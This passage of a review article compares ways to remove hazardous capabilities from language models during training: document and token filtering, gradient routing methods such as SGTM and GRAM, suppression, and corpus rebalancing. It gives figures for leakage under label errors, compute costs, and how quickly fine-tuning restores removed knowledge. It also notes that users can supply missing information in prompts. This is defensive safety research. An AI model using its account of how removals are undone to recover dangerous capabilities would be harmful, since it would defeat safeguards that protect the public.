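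Leakage in the 64-million-parameter model stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 at error rates of up to 40 percent. Shilov and colleagues repeated the test on models with 8, 18 and 34 million parameters, and larger models consistently leaked less. The researchers contrast this with evidence from data poisoning, where the number of malicious documents needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow. If the same is true of hazardous documents, filters for larger models must miss a smaller share of them. The leakage trend comes from only four small models, so it is weak evidence about a model thousands of times larger.

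Two features of the measure could make leakage look smaller than it is. First, Shilov and colleagues did not apply logit calibration here, although they used it elsewhere to correct losses inflated by ablation. An inflated forget loss would match a point on the curve with fewer Spanish tokens. Second, leakage is measured in equivalent tokens, not as the fraction of Spanish learned. A model learns far more from the first million tokens of a language than from the hundredth million, so a leakage of 0.7 percent doesn't mean the model retained only 0.7 percent of what it could have learned.

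### Whether unlabelled text really updates the designated part

Forget loss after ablation shows the result of absorption but not the mechanism. To study the mechanism directly, Shilov and colleagues took an SGTM model trained with perfect labels and gave it test stories in both languages without applying any masks. For each story, they measured the size of the gradients on the designated and general parameters, relative to the size of the parameters in each group.

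Spanish stories produced much larger relative gradients in the designated parameters than in the general ones, and English stories did the reverse. The designated parameters also responded far more strongly to Spanish than to English. This pattern is expected under absorption, because an unlabelled Spanish story would mostly change the parameters that the developer plans to delete.

The general parameters showed less separation. Their gradients were nearly as large for Spanish as for English, which seems hard to reconcile with such low leakage. Shilov and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that the direction of the gradients matters as well as their size. For example, updates from different Spanish stories might partly cancel, or change things that have little to do with Spanish.

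The model in this test had also already learned from perfect labels to separate the languages. If a missed document appears early in training, before the designated part has learned anything useful, that part can't absorb it. The leakage results include documents from every stage of training, so early leakage can't have been severe in those experiments. But a capability with very few labelled examples might take longer to localize.

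### When harmless text gets a hazard label

Shilov and colleagues varied both kinds of classifier error in the bilingual task. Filtering removes every English story that the classifier wrongly flags. SGTM trains on these stories but lets them update only the designated parameters, so deleting those parameters also removes most of what the model learned from them.

SGTM had a higher retain loss than filtering for most combinations of the two error rates. The gap was widest when the classifier was good and shrank as the classifier got worse. SGTM did better on forget loss whenever the classifier missed any Spanish, especially when it caught 40 to 80 percent of it. Filtering could match SGTM on forget loss only with perfect recall, which in practice requires a low threshold and produces many false positives.

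These experiments always included a set of English stories with correct retain labels, equal to 10 percent of the English text. Those stories trained the general parameters to work alone and may have limited the damage from false positives. Without them, the designated part could learn features from wrongly flagged English that absorb unlabelled English too, since absorption doesn't depend on whether the text is harmful. No one appears to have measured the size of this effect.

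### Half the labels missing on dual-use text

Roland and colleagues ran the test on the most realistic material, removing half the labels from the data for gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM). They used 400-million-parameter models and the same four dual-use domains as before. They compared GRAM with filtering and with a method that trains a general model first and then fits a low-rank adapter for each domain. Filtering and the adapter method had to treat unlabelled text as general, whereas GRAM trains every module on it.

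The scores are compute ratios with every module or adapter deleted, averaged over three runs.

| Method | General text | Removed domains |
|---|---|---|
| GRAM, half the labels | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Filtering, half the labels | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| Low-rank adapters, half the labels | not stated | 0.85 |
| Filtering, all the labels | 0.92 | not stated |

GRAM lost three hundredths on general text and removed much more of the four domains, even though its settings let labelled domain text also update the general parameters about half the time. These parameters had more exposure to domain text than the filtered model did, so something other than masking must have limited what they learned.

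Roland and colleagues hypothesize that absorption explains this, but they haven't investigated it directly. They also made the modules much smaller for this test, which is one of several changes that might have contributed.

Deleting all the modules is the easiest case for GRAM. Because every module learns from unlabelled text, some virology could end up in the cybersecurity module. That does no harm if the developer deletes both the virology and cybersecurity modules, but a customer who pays for cybersecurity would also receive that virology. Roland and colleagues say that modules learn far less from unrelated text than from their own domain. But the published scores for this experiment cover only the model with every module deleted, so they don't show how much virology remains when another module is kept.

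### Making filtering work with imperfect labels

Data filters can target individual tokens instead of whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026) took this approach in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, aiming for models that lacked medical knowledge but still understood biology. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web text.

The experiments tested two versions, loss masking and removal. Loss masking keeps the medical tokens as context but never trains the model to predict them. Removal also skips training on these tokens, and it replaces each one with a placeholder so that the model can't use it as context either. Both keep the rest of the document in training.

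Token filtering addresses a weakness of document labels: a mostly harmless document can contain a short hazardous passage. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some French from phrases quoted in English documents. A document-level classifier must either discard the whole document or let the passage through. In their comparison at 521 million parameters, token filtering reached the same medical loss as document filtering, with a lower loss on biology.

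The difference was largest at 1.8 billion parameters. An unfiltered model needed about one seven-thousandth of the compute to match the medical loss of the model trained with token removal, and about one thirtieth to match that of the model trained with document filtering.

Those results used a good classifier, with an F1 score of 0.894 on held-out web text. Rathi and Radford labelled a sample of tokens with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can describe, and then trained a classifier that needs less compute to reproduce the labels. To test the effect of worse labels, they randomly flipped some of the classifier's decisions and trained models of up to 521 million parameters using the resulting labels.

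Filtering became much less effective with even small increases in error, then its effectiveness levelled off as errors became common. This drop agrees with the bilingual experiment, where a few missed stories weakened a filter. The classifier already disagreed with the reference labels on about 11 percent of tokens, and flipping one decision in ten raises this to about 19 percent by the paper's formula.

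Rathi and Radford's remedy is to flag tokens much more aggressively. At a low threshold, the classifier removes nearly all the medical text, along with a good deal of harmless text. A large enough model can learn its other abilities from the harmless text that remains. As the models got larger, the aggressively filtered ones came closer to the goal of high medical loss and low loss elsewhere. At any given size, however, more filtering also made the models worse at everything else.

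Lowering the classifier's threshold is a serious alternative to gradient routing for a developer with plenty of compute and harmless text. But the threshold experiment used the study's best classifier, so it is stronger evidence that high recall helps than that a poor classifier is good enough. A lower threshold also can't catch a hazardous passage that the classifier scores as clearly harmless, unless the developer discards most of the corpus.

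Better classifiers may not require detailed labels. Rathi and Radford trained token classifiers on labels for whole sentences or documents, and these made only slightly worse filters. They also used small classifiers to label training data for larger ones. The larger token classifier was more accurate than the small one that labelled its data, but the larger document classifier was less accurate. Rathi and Radford point out that their labels ultimately came from models far more capable than the ones they were training. The developer of the most capable model may not have a more capable model to label its data.

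Nobody appears to have compared token filtering with gradient routing on the same noisy labels. The two methods could use the same classifier, and the choice between them would depend on its errors. Token filtering loses harmless text when the classifier is set for high recall, whereas gradient routing can use a stricter classifier and rely on absorption to handle the hazardous text it misses.

### Errors that follow a pattern

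Almost all the tests of absorption drop labels at random, so a missed Spanish story is just like a labelled one, and a missed virology paper closely resembles some of the labelled papers. Real classifiers are more likely to miss particular kinds of document, such as hazardous instructions in plain language, in a less common language or in computer code. Roland and colleagues list such errors among their open questions.

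A small change to the toy model shows why unusual missed documents matter. Suppose labelled documents have already trained the designated part to give the full answer on similar text, but it supplies only a share s of the answer on an unusual kind of hazardous document that the classifier missed. The general parameters can learn the remaining 1 − s from features that only the unusual documents contain. If s is 0.9, they learn a tenth of the answer. If the classifier misses documents because they look different from the rest, s might be 0.2, and the general parameters would learn 80 percent of it.

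Random errors may also make filtering look worse than it would in practice. When labels go missing at random, the missed documents cover the entire subject, so a model trained on the filtered data can learn all of it. If a classifier misses only one kind of document, the model can learn only that part of the subject. Tests that use random errors could therefore overstate the advantage of gradient routing in two ways, though the size of the overstatement depends on what the missed documents contain.

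Some evidence suggests that absorption extends beyond close copies of the labelled data. When Cloud and colleagues routed the token "California" to one dimension of a model, that dimension also became associated with other American states. In a virology experiment, they tested whether the same effect could help remove a capability, routing 20 labelled tokens to 80 MLP neurons in each of eight layers of a 700-million-parameter model.

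Deleting those neurons initially raised loss by 1.94 on general web text and by 1.69 on text about hazardous biology. Cloud and colleagues then fine-tuned the model for 32 steps on web text to repair it, and for 20 more on two hazardous biology documents to see whether the knowledge came back. Loss on hazardous biology was still 0.18 higher than before the deletion, compared with 0.03 for web text. Excluding the 20 labelled tokens from the calculation only reduced the hazardous biology figure to 0.17.

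The deletion therefore removed more than the ability to predict a list of words. But unlabelled words in a virology paper usually appear next to labelled ones, so this test is easier than one using hazardous documents that contain none of the expected vocabulary. The experiment also had no filtered model for comparison. The labelling errors in the Wikipedia experiment by Shilov and colleagues are more realistic because the labels came from a working topic classifier.

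### What label errors do to a rebalanced corpus

Wrong or missing labels cause different problems for decorrelation. In the earlier corpus of 1,000 documents, 90 of the 100 hazardous documents and 100 of the 900 harmless ones used specialist vocabulary. Giving the four combinations of hazard and vocabulary equal total weight made the two independent and reduced the effective sample size to 131.

If the classifier misses one hazardous document in five, equally often with and without specialist vocabulary, 18 of the 20 missed documents go into the harmless specialist cell and two into the harmless plain cell. The developer still gives each cell a weight of 250, but some of the weight in the harmless cells now belongs to hazardous documents. Hazardous documents therefore carry 57.6 percent of the weight among specialist documents and 50.1 percent among plain ones, and the effective sample size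 falls to about 108.

That is a mild failure, with a correlation of about 0.08, down from 0.60 before reweighting. The table also shows two other patterns of error. In one, the classifier again misses 20 hazardous documents, but these include eight of the ten written in plain language. In the other, it flags every hazardous document but also 1 percent of the harmless ones.

| Labelling errors | True hazard share, specialist | True hazard share, plain | Effective sample size |
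|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 50.0% | 131 |
| One hazardous document in five missed, evenly | 57.6% | 50.1% | 108 |
| One in five missed, mostly plain | 55.4% | 50.5% | 31 |
| 1% of harmless documents flagged | 49.5% | 27.8% | 205 |

When the classifier misses mostly plain documents, the hazard shares still look acceptable, but only two documents remain in the plain hazardous cell. Each gets a weight of 125, so the model would train on each one 625 times in five passes through the corpus. When the classifier instead produces false positives, eight harmless documents join the ten hazardous ones in that cell, and the correlation rises to about 0.22. The effective sample size also increases, so a developer who checked only that number would think the labels had improved.

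Reweighting is therefore most sensitive to errors in its rarest cells, where a classifier has the fewest examples to learn from. Filling empty cells with new documents avoids much of this problem. Under the theory of Dorrell and colleagues, the best network depends on which combinations of variables occur in the data, and mislabelling a document does not change its true combination. The developer might write unnecessary documents for a cell that only appeared empty, but they would do little harm to the separation.

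Decorrelation might also produce a form of absorption. Once units are separate, every document trains the network in the same way, whether or not it has a label. A missed hazardous document would activate the hazard units and mostly update them, so deleting those units would remove what it taught. This is an inference from the theory and from the gradient-routing results, and no published experiment appears to test it. It also assumes that the data has already produced separate units. Gradient routing uses labelled examples to create that separation, while decorrelation depends on separation being efficient for the network.

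Labels also matter when the developer looks for the units to delete. If the search compares activity on documents labelled hazardous and harmless, and the classifier that labelled them relied on jargon, the search could pick out units that respond to specialist vocabulary instead of hazardous content. Using a small set of carefully checked documents for the comparison could prevent this, and would take much less work than checking the whole corpus.

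### Routing by cluster instead of by hazard

Gradient routing can also work without hazard labels during training. *Learn to be Unlearned* (2026) describes Clustered Gradient Routing, which sorts the training data into groups with similar meanings before anyone decides which groups to remove. It divides the model's parameters into separate blocks, and a small router learns which block should receive most of the update from each group. All the blocks take part in the forward pass.

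When someone asks for a document to be removed, the developer freezes the router, finds the block associated with that document, and applies an existing unlearning method to that block alone. On TOFU and MUSE, two standard tests of unlearning, this preserved more of the model's general usefulness than applying the unlearning methods normally, while forgetting and the remaining privacy risk were about the same. Unlike SGTM and GRAM, the method doesn't delete the whole block.

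Clustering can group a hazardous document that a classifier would have missed with similar documents, so that it updates the same block as they do. But clustering groups documents by meaning, and a hazardous protocol may be closer in meaning to legitimate biology than to other hazardous text. Its block would then contain a lot of knowledge worth keeping. Hazardous documents on different subjects could also end up in different blocks, and the developer would have to find and edit each of those blocks.

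The entries below describe how label errors affect each method. Those for reweighting come from the arithmetic above, and those for adding documents and clustered routing are inferences.

| Method | Labels it needs | Effect of false negatives | Effect of false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | Hazard, for each document | The model learns from every missed document | Whole harmless documents drop out of training |
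| Token filtering | Hazard, for each token, though its classifier can learn from document labels | The model learns from missed tokens; a lower threshold leaves fewer | Harmless tokens drop out, but the rest of the document stays |
| Reweighting or subsampling | Hazard and every variable to separate from it | Small imbalance if errors are even; extreme weights if they fall in a rare cell | Harmless documents distort the rare hazardous cells |
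| Adding documents to empty cells | Enough to find the empty cells, and later the units | Little effect on separation; possibly unnecessary new documents | The developer may overlook an empty cell |
| DEMix | Domain, for each document | The general expert learns from missed documents | Harmless text trains an expert that the developer deletes |
| Expand, Route, Ablate | Hazard, for some stories or tokens | Partial absorption when labels are missing at random | Ablation removes some harmless knowledge |
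| SGTM | Confident hazard labels, and confident retain labels for some harmless text | Leakage of 0.005 to 0.02 in the 64-million-parameter model; no absorption for hazardous text with a retain label | Harmless text trains only the designated part |
| GRAM | Domain, for some of the text | Compute ratio of 0.60 on removed domains with half the labels, compared with 0.85 for filtering | Harmless text trains a module, and the general parameters only some of the time |
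| Clustered routing | None during training; examples to forget at removal | Missed documents may share a block with similar ones | Unlearning may damage harmless knowledge in the same block |

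## What removal costs and whether it lasts

Removing a capability has drawbacks even with perfect labels. The model may need more training to reach the same general ability, and it may lose knowledge of related topics. These drawbacks are easier to justify if the capability stays out of the model than if a short round of fine-tuning restores it.

### The first test on virology

An early worry about gradient routing was that it might always multiply the cost of training by ten or more. The first results on dual-use material, from the 700-million-parameter virology experiment, did little to settle this. After deletion and fine-tuning, loss had risen more on hazardous biology than on web text.

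That comparison gave web text a better chance to recover, because the fine-tuning used 32 different examples of it but only two hazardous biology documents, repeated ten times. Cloud and colleagues therefore reran the test by retraining the damaged model on its original mixture of data, which included some hazardous biology. Over twelve repetitions, loss on web text returned almost to its original level, while loss on hazardous biology stayed about 0.1 above its own. The deletion had a modest lasting effect, but the experiment couldn't show how the model compared with one that had never seen virology.

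Judging by the losses that Shilov and colleagues measured on Wikipedia, this early form of gradient routing had roughly five times the penalty of filtering. Newer forms have a much smaller penalty.

### Removing biology from Wikipedia

The most realistic test of selective gradient masking (SGTM) used a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with two data filters. The weak filter left out articles labelled as biology. The strict filter also left out medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment, the topics most likely to contain biology that the labels miss. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so the filtered models trained for more steps on the remaining articles.

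To express the results as costs, the researchers trained ordinary models of four sizes and fitted a curve of the form

loss = a × C⁻ᵇ,

where C is the training compute and a and b are constants. From this curve they could read how much compute an ordinary model would need to match each final loss. A compute penalty of 38 percent means that an ordinary model could have reached the same loss with 38 percent less compute. A high penalty is the goal on biology and a cost everywhere else.

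| Test articles | Weak filter | Strict filter | SGTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| Culture, geography, history | −10% | −15% | 5% |

The filtered models have negative penalties on general knowledge because they saw more general articles than the ordinary model did. SGTM's penalty was 5 percent, though Shilov and colleagues also give it as 6 percent in places, apparently for the same result. They attribute the penalty to the extra computation needed to mask gradients, but they calculate it from final losses, so it reflects how much the model learned, not how fast it ran. Biology articles made up 3.7 percent of the text and couldn't train the general parameters, which may account for much of the penalty.

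A developer who would otherwise filter the data loses more than 5 percent by using SGTM. With the same compute, the weak filter produced general knowledge equivalent to 110 percent of ordinary training and SGTM produced 95 percent, so SGTM was about 14 percent behind the filter.

SGTM's largest penalty was in neighbouring subjects. Some loss there is hard to avoid because biology articles teach a model things that help with medicine, and even the weak filter had a 7 percent penalty. SGTM's was 38 percent, although it trained on all the medicine, chemistry and environment articles. Shilov and colleagues interpret this as the model learning less biology from those articles while keeping some of their other content. Absorption could also have moved useful medicine into the designated part, since most of these articles were unlabelled and the whole network was active during training on them.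 The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, so it is unclear how much of the penalty comes from losing knowledge a developer would want to keep.

SGTM does better than either filter when the methods are compared at equal retain loss instead of equal compute. At any given loss on general or neighbouring topics, SGTM had a higher biology loss. The same pattern appeared when Shilov and colleagues used articles on the military and warfare as the forget data, so it isn't specific to biology.

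The durability of the removal was tested by fine-tuning each model on an equal mixture of forget and retain articles until its biology loss matched that of a model trained on everything.

| Model | Steps to recover | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

The training corpus contained about 137 million tokens of biology. The SGTM and strictly filtered models needed about two thirds of that amount to recover, while the model unlearned with RMU needed about a tenth. The difference between 325 and 350 steps is too small to rank SGTM above the weak filter.

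General weakness doesn't explain SGTM's slow recovery. Shilov and colleagues tested this by comparing SGTM with versions of the filtered models saved after 8,000 or 8,500 of the 9,689 training steps. SGTM still took about as long to recover as the weakly filtered model, and its biology loss stayed higher than the strictly filtered model's for roughly the first 100 steps of recovery.

In the check, SGTM's biology loss fell faster than the weakly filtered model's at first, and then the two followed the same course. Some of the biology knowledge was apparently only suppressed and came back easily, while the rest was as hard to relearn as if the model had never seen biology articles.

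All these results are for the model after ablation. Before ablation, the default settings gave a compute penalty of 85 percent on biology, and the version with a larger designated part and looser masks reduced this to 30 percent. That version had a better full model but a less thorough removal, with a penalty on biology after ablation of 88 percent, compared with 95 percent for the weak filter.

### One model in place of five

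Gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) are meant for a developer who wants several combinations of capabilities. Roland and colleagues score them with the compute ratio, which resembles the compute penalty but uses the learning curve of an ordinary model of the same size. They measure that model's loss about 100 times during training and fit

L(s) = A(s + s₀)^(−α),

where s is the number of training steps and A, s₀ and α are constants. Solving for s converts any loss into the step at which the ordinary model reached it:

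s = (A/L)^(1/α) − s₀.

The compute ratio is this step divided by the step that corresponds to the ordinary model's final loss. A 38 percent penalty means a ratio of roughly 0.62.

The conversion magnifies small differences in loss. If α is 0.1 and s₀ is 0, a model whose loss is 5 percent higher than the ordinary model's has a ratio of 1.05⁻¹⁰, or about 0.61. So a ratio of 0.6 on a removed domain doesn't mean the model has lost 40 percent of its knowledge.

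In their main experiment, Roland and colleagues trained 800-million-parameter models on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and general scientific papers. They added about 40 million tokens from each of the four dual-use domains. Producing the five configurations, one with none of the domains and four with one domain each, took five training runs with filtering and one with GRAM.

GRAM's performance was close to that of filtering on general text, retained domains and removed domains. GRAM was also about as resistant as filtering to fine-tuning on the removed domains. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that trains a finished model to make its predictions on the data to be forgotten as uncertain as possible. It lowered performance on the removed domains, but fine-tuning reversed most of the effect.

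The same methods had similar strengths and weaknesses in the smaller experiment, which used children's stories and 26-million-parameter models. The table shows the average compute ratios.

| Method | General stories | Retained themes | Removed themes | Removed themes after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Low-rank adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
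| Separate fully fine-tuned copies | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The adapters scored lowest on removed themes, but they also scored lowest on general stories. The ratio of the first score to the second is between 0.81 and 0.83 for every method except MaxEnt, where it is 0.87. This is a crude adjustment, but it suggests that the adapters' low score on removed themes reflects a weaker model more than better removal.

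Low-rank adapters (LoRA) are the strongest alternative to GRAM. In the 800-million-parameter experiment, where every document had a label, they worked about as well as GRAM for the same training compute. They also have a safety advantage, because the general model trains only on filtered data and stays frozen while the adapters learn each domain. A developer with good labels and a few separate domains would have little reason to choose GRAM, which is more complicated. Roland and colleagues note that adapters suit small domains and a single pass through the data, but may lack the capacity to learn a domain from much more text.

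GRAM and adapters differed when several domains were on at once, which matters for a customer who needs both virology and cybersecurity. GRAM predicted virology as well with all four modules active as with the virology module alone, although it had never trained in exactly that configuration with domain labels. Adapters performed worse in every category when all four were active. They also lost their advantage when half the labels were missing, because GRAM then removed much more of the domains.

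Roland and colleagues also scaled a module's output gradually from zero to its full value. Performance on the module's domain rose steadily to about the level of an ordinary model, and performance on general text stayed the same. This is good evidence that the module holds most of what distinguishes the full model from the ablated one.

GRAM's fivefold saving over filtering assumes that a developer needs five configurations. A developer who wants only one restricted model can train it on filtered data in a single run, and GRAM then saves nothing. Four modules allow sixteen configurations, which would take sixteen filtered runs, so GRAM saves more as customers need more of them. GRAM also has to store the modules. At 800 million parameters, the four modules added about 197 million, or roughly a quarter, though a model with one module active uses only about 49 million of these.

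Using more modules also seems feasible. In the story experiments, Roland and colleagues increased the number of removable themes from 4 to 20 while keeping the total amount of text for them the same. The ratio for retained themes stayed around 0.9, and general performance around 0.88. Removal became somewhat less complete as the number of themes grew, probably because each module had less text to learn from. The ratios on removed themes were between 0.65 and 0.74.

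### What changes in larger models

A method that works on a small model may fail or become too expensive on a large one. Roland and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and increased the training text from about 1 billion to 99 billion tokens, with the four domains always making up about 1 percent of it. At each size they compared GRAM, adapters and a filtered model, all set to keep virology and remove the other three domains.

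Both methods gave results close to those of filtering at every model size. General performance stayed near that of an ordinary model, while the gap on removed domains widened as the models grew. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models mostly learn basic language from any text, so a filtered model can learn much of what it needs for a missing domain from other text. Larger models also learn facts specific to the domain, which general text doesn't supply.

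However, these ratios compare each model with an ordinary model of the same size. Roland and colleagues point out that the bigger models are still better at the removed domains in absolute terms. A large model that falls far short of a strong baseline can still know more about cybersecurity than a small model that almost matches a weak one. Because danger depends on what a model can do, a falling compute ratio is not enough to show that a larger ablated model is safer.

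The larger models also recovered less of the removed domains after fine-tuning, but part of this trend may come from the test. Roland and colleagues fine-tuned on half a million tokens per domain, which is about a fifth of the domain text in the smallest model's original corpus but only about 0.2 percent of that in the largest model's. An attacker with access to a large model may also have more text to use.

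Roland and colleagues trained each method only once at 2 billion and 5 billion parameters, so the evidence is weakest for these largest models. At 5 billion, GRAM's score on virology was unexpectedly high. Roland and colleagues attribute this to a change in how they combined small batches, which made the modules learn more effectively while the model was still seeing extra domain data. They expect a properly adjusted run to score closer to filtering.

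### Making a topic harder to relearn than filtering does

These comparisons use filtering as the standard for durability, but a model can resist relearning better than one that never saw the forget data. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with suppression during training. Medicine was the topic to remove, and the models had 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters and were trained on educational web text.

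They first filtered out the most medical documents, which made up a fifth of the text. For suppression, they followed every 50 ordinary training steps with one step that made the model worse at predicting the most medical of these documents. For comparison, they trained some models with document filtering alone and others with Rathi and Radford's token filtering, and they applied RMU to models already trained with document filtering.

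The table shows how many tokens of medical research papers each model had to be fine-tuned on before it predicted such papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered data.

| Model size | Document filtering | Token filtering | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.16 million | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
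| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 0.23 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

At the largest model size, suppression multiplied the fine-tuning needed to restore the capability by about 20. It raised loss on general text by only 0.01 compared with no filtering. Loss on the correct answers to biology questions rose by 0.59, compared with 0.44 for document filtering and 1.01 for token filtering. Timing seems to matter, since RMU was applied after training and added little resistance at any size.

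But every model recovered, and 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01 percent of the text used to train the largest one. The advantage also depended on the test. On medical questions, the suppressed model did worse than the document-filtered one throughout fine-tuning, but by the end the token-filtered model did just as badly as the suppressed one. Glarou and Jaggi trained each model only once and used a weaker form of suppression at the largest size, so the exact trend with scale is uncertain.

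These token counts are much smaller than those from the Wikipedia test. With document filtering alone, the models in *DETER* recovered after 0.10 to 0.13 million tokens, whereas the weakly filtered Wikipedia model needed 85 million. The choice of target probably explains the difference. The unfiltered models in *DETER* had learned medicine from web pages, but the test used research papers, so another model could partly catch up by learning how papers are written. In the Wikipedia test, the ordinary model had already trained on the same kind of article that the test used. A developer therefore can't use these two sets of numbers to compare the durability of SGTM and suppression.

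This difference may also explain a disagreement about scale. Roland and colleagues found that larger filtered models recovered less after a fixed amount of fine-tuning. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, document filtering became slightly easier to undo as models grew, and the number of tokens needed to undo it fell from 0.13 million to 0.10 million. Whether filtering seems more durable at scale therefore depends on how researchers measure recovery.

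Glarou and Jaggi leave a comparison with SGTM to future work. Suppression has a narrower use than gradient routing, because it gives the developer no part of the model to delete and no way to restore medical capability for a vetted hospital. But for a model that should never have the capability, a developer should compare gradient routing with filtering plus suppression, not just with filtering.

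### What decorrelation would cost

No one has measured the drawbacks or durability of decorrelation in language models, but the earlier corpus of 1,000 documents gives a rough idea of the drawbacks. It had 100 hazardous documents and 800 harmless, plainly written ones.

Reweighting the four combinations of hazard and vocabulary to equal size cut the effective sample size to 131 and reduced the share of training spent on harmless plain text from 80 percent to 25 percent. If the developer reweights by sampling some documents more often than others, training would have to run 3.2 times as long to include as much harmless plain text as before. The milder reweighting, which keeps the overall shares of hazardous and specialist text, leaves 73 percent of training for harmless plain text, so training would take only about 10 percent longer.

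In a real corpus, hazardous text is likely to be much rarer than one document in ten. The milder reweighting would then need almost no extra compute, because it can't reduce the share of harmless plain text by more than the hazardous share of the corpus. But it could still put very large weights on a few documents, and the memorisation experiments by Ghosal and colleagues don't show how many times a rare combination can be repeated before memorisation becomes a problem.

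Writing new documents avoids the repetition but makes the corpus bigger. Adding the 710 plain hazardous documents needed to remove the correlation would lengthen each pass through the corpus by 71 percent, whereas adding ten documents to an empty cell would lengthen it by 1 percent. New text can also introduce a new correlation. If one language model writes all the plain hazardous documents, its style will reliably indicate hazard, and the network might learn to represent that style instead of the hazard. This is an inference, but it is the same problem as taking all the toxic text from a single forum.

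A rebalanced corpus also misrepresents the text that the model will process in use. After reweighting to equal cells, hazardous documents carry half of the weight among plain documents, compared with about 1 percent in the original corpus. If the model predicted once per plain document whether it was hazardous, and always gave both answers a probability of one half, its loss would exceed that of a model with the correct probabilities by about 0.63 per document, or 0.0006 per token in a document of 1,000 tokens. This error would barely affect the average loss, but it might matter more for what the model writes. Li and colleagues found that models trained on more toxic text produced more of it by default, and a rebalanced model could produce more hazardous text until someone deleted the right units.

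Durability is even harder to estimate. Modular units would make deletion cleaner, but the theory by Dorrell and colleagues doesn't cover how fast a network relearns a deleted capability. If the developer missed some of the hazard units, fine-tuning could build on them. This risk is smaller with gradient routing because the developer knows which parameters to delete, but the quick early recovery under SGTM suggests that some risk remains.

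The next table summarizes the drawbacks. The entries for reweighting and adding documents are calculated from the 1,000-document example, and the others are measurements from different models and datasets. Scores for stories are compute ratios.

| Method | Training needed | Cost to wanted abilities | Recovery after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | One run for each configuration | On Wikipedia, a 7% penalty on neighbouring topics with the weak filter and 67% with the strict one | 325 to 350 steps on Wikipedia |
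| SGTM | One run for a full and an ablated model | Penalties of 5% on general topics and 38% on neighbouring ones | 350 steps on Wikipedia |
| GRAM | One run for up to 16 configurations with four modules | 0.94 on general stories, compared with 0.96 for filtering | From 0.77 to 0.86 on removed story themes |
| Low-rank adapters | About the compute of one run, divided between the general model and the adapters | Close to filtering on dual-use text, but worse when several adapters are active | From 0.69 to 0.77 on removed story themes |
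| Filtering with suppression | One run for each configuration, plus one extra step in every 50 | Little on general text, more on biology | About 20 times the tokens that filtering needs, at 1.03 billion parameters |
| Unlearning after training | One run, plus a short extra stage for each configuration | 0.96 on general stories with MaxEnt | 50 steps on Wikipedia with RMU; from 0.84 to 0.98 on stories with MaxEnt |
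| Reweighting | 1.1 to 3.2 times as long | Unmeasured | Unmeasured |
| Adding ten documents to an empty cell | About 1% longer | Unmeasured | Unmeasured |

### Problems that every method shares

A user can supply the missing knowledge in the prompt, without changing the model. A model that was never trained on information about a virus can still answer questions about it when given a paper on the subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models were vulnerable in this way, and Shilov and colleagues expect the same of SGTM. Decorrelation would have the same weakness, because it also aims to preserve the general skills that let a model use information in its prompt. Removal therefore protects best against users who don't have the dangerous information, and developers would still need other safeguards against those who do.

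Most of these experiments also measure loss, which shows how well a model predicts text about a subject, not whether it could help someone carry out a dangerous task. Shilov and colleagues checked whether a few badly predicted tokens caused SGTM's high biology loss, and found moderately higher losses across many tokens. In a few example sentences, Roland and colleagues found that deleting a module mainly affected technical words, such as "latency" and "viral" in a sentence about herpes. Both results suggest that the models lost knowledge of the subject, but what remains might still be enough to complete a dangerous task, since a person may need only a few correct steps.

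Better tests need larger models, since Shilov and colleagues say their models were too small for tests of dangerous knowledge such as WMDP to give meaningful results. Biology, their forget data, made up almost 4 percent of the corpus, but truly hazardous material is likely to be much rarer. Larger models learn more from each example, so a few documents that escape a filter, or a small amount of fine-tuning, could affect them more. The largest model in any of these routing experiments had 5 billion parameters, and Roland and colleagues evaluated it before any of the training that turns a language model into an assistant.

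## Combining the two methods

Decorrelation can make a network more likely to separate two kinds of knowledge, and gradient routing can determine where each kind is stored, so a developer might gain from using both. Nobody appears to have trained a gradient-routed model on a decorrelated corpus. The closest existing design is the NULL, from *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026). In a NULL, a fixed rule assigns some neurons to each source of text, and the repetition of facts across sources determines what the rest of the network keeps.

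### Separate neurons for each source

A source can be a single article, a publisher or a cluster of similar documents. Each MLP layer has a backbone of neurons that are always active and a larger pool of sink neurons. The source's identifier seeds a random number generator, which picks a small subset of the pool for that source. The other sink neurons output zero, so they receive no gradient. Training is otherwise ordinary and needs no hazard labels.

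The design came from a failed attempt at strict gradient masking. In their earlier paper, *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal and colleagues let repeated stories update only the memorisation neurons and all other stories update only the general neurons. Even before deletion, the model predicted new stories worse than an ordinary model, because the general neurons had learned nothing from the repeated stories. Deleting the memorisation neurons did further damage, which increased as training went on, because the general neurons had adapted to their presence.

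Both problems were largely avoided when each repeated story had its own subset of sinks and also updated the shared neurons. In models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, deleting the sinks closed at least half of the gap between the loss on repeated stories and on new ones. Performance on new stories was about the same as with ordinary training. In smaller experiments, the method still worked when 10 percent of repetitions had wrong identifiers, but it isolated the stories much less well at 50 percent.

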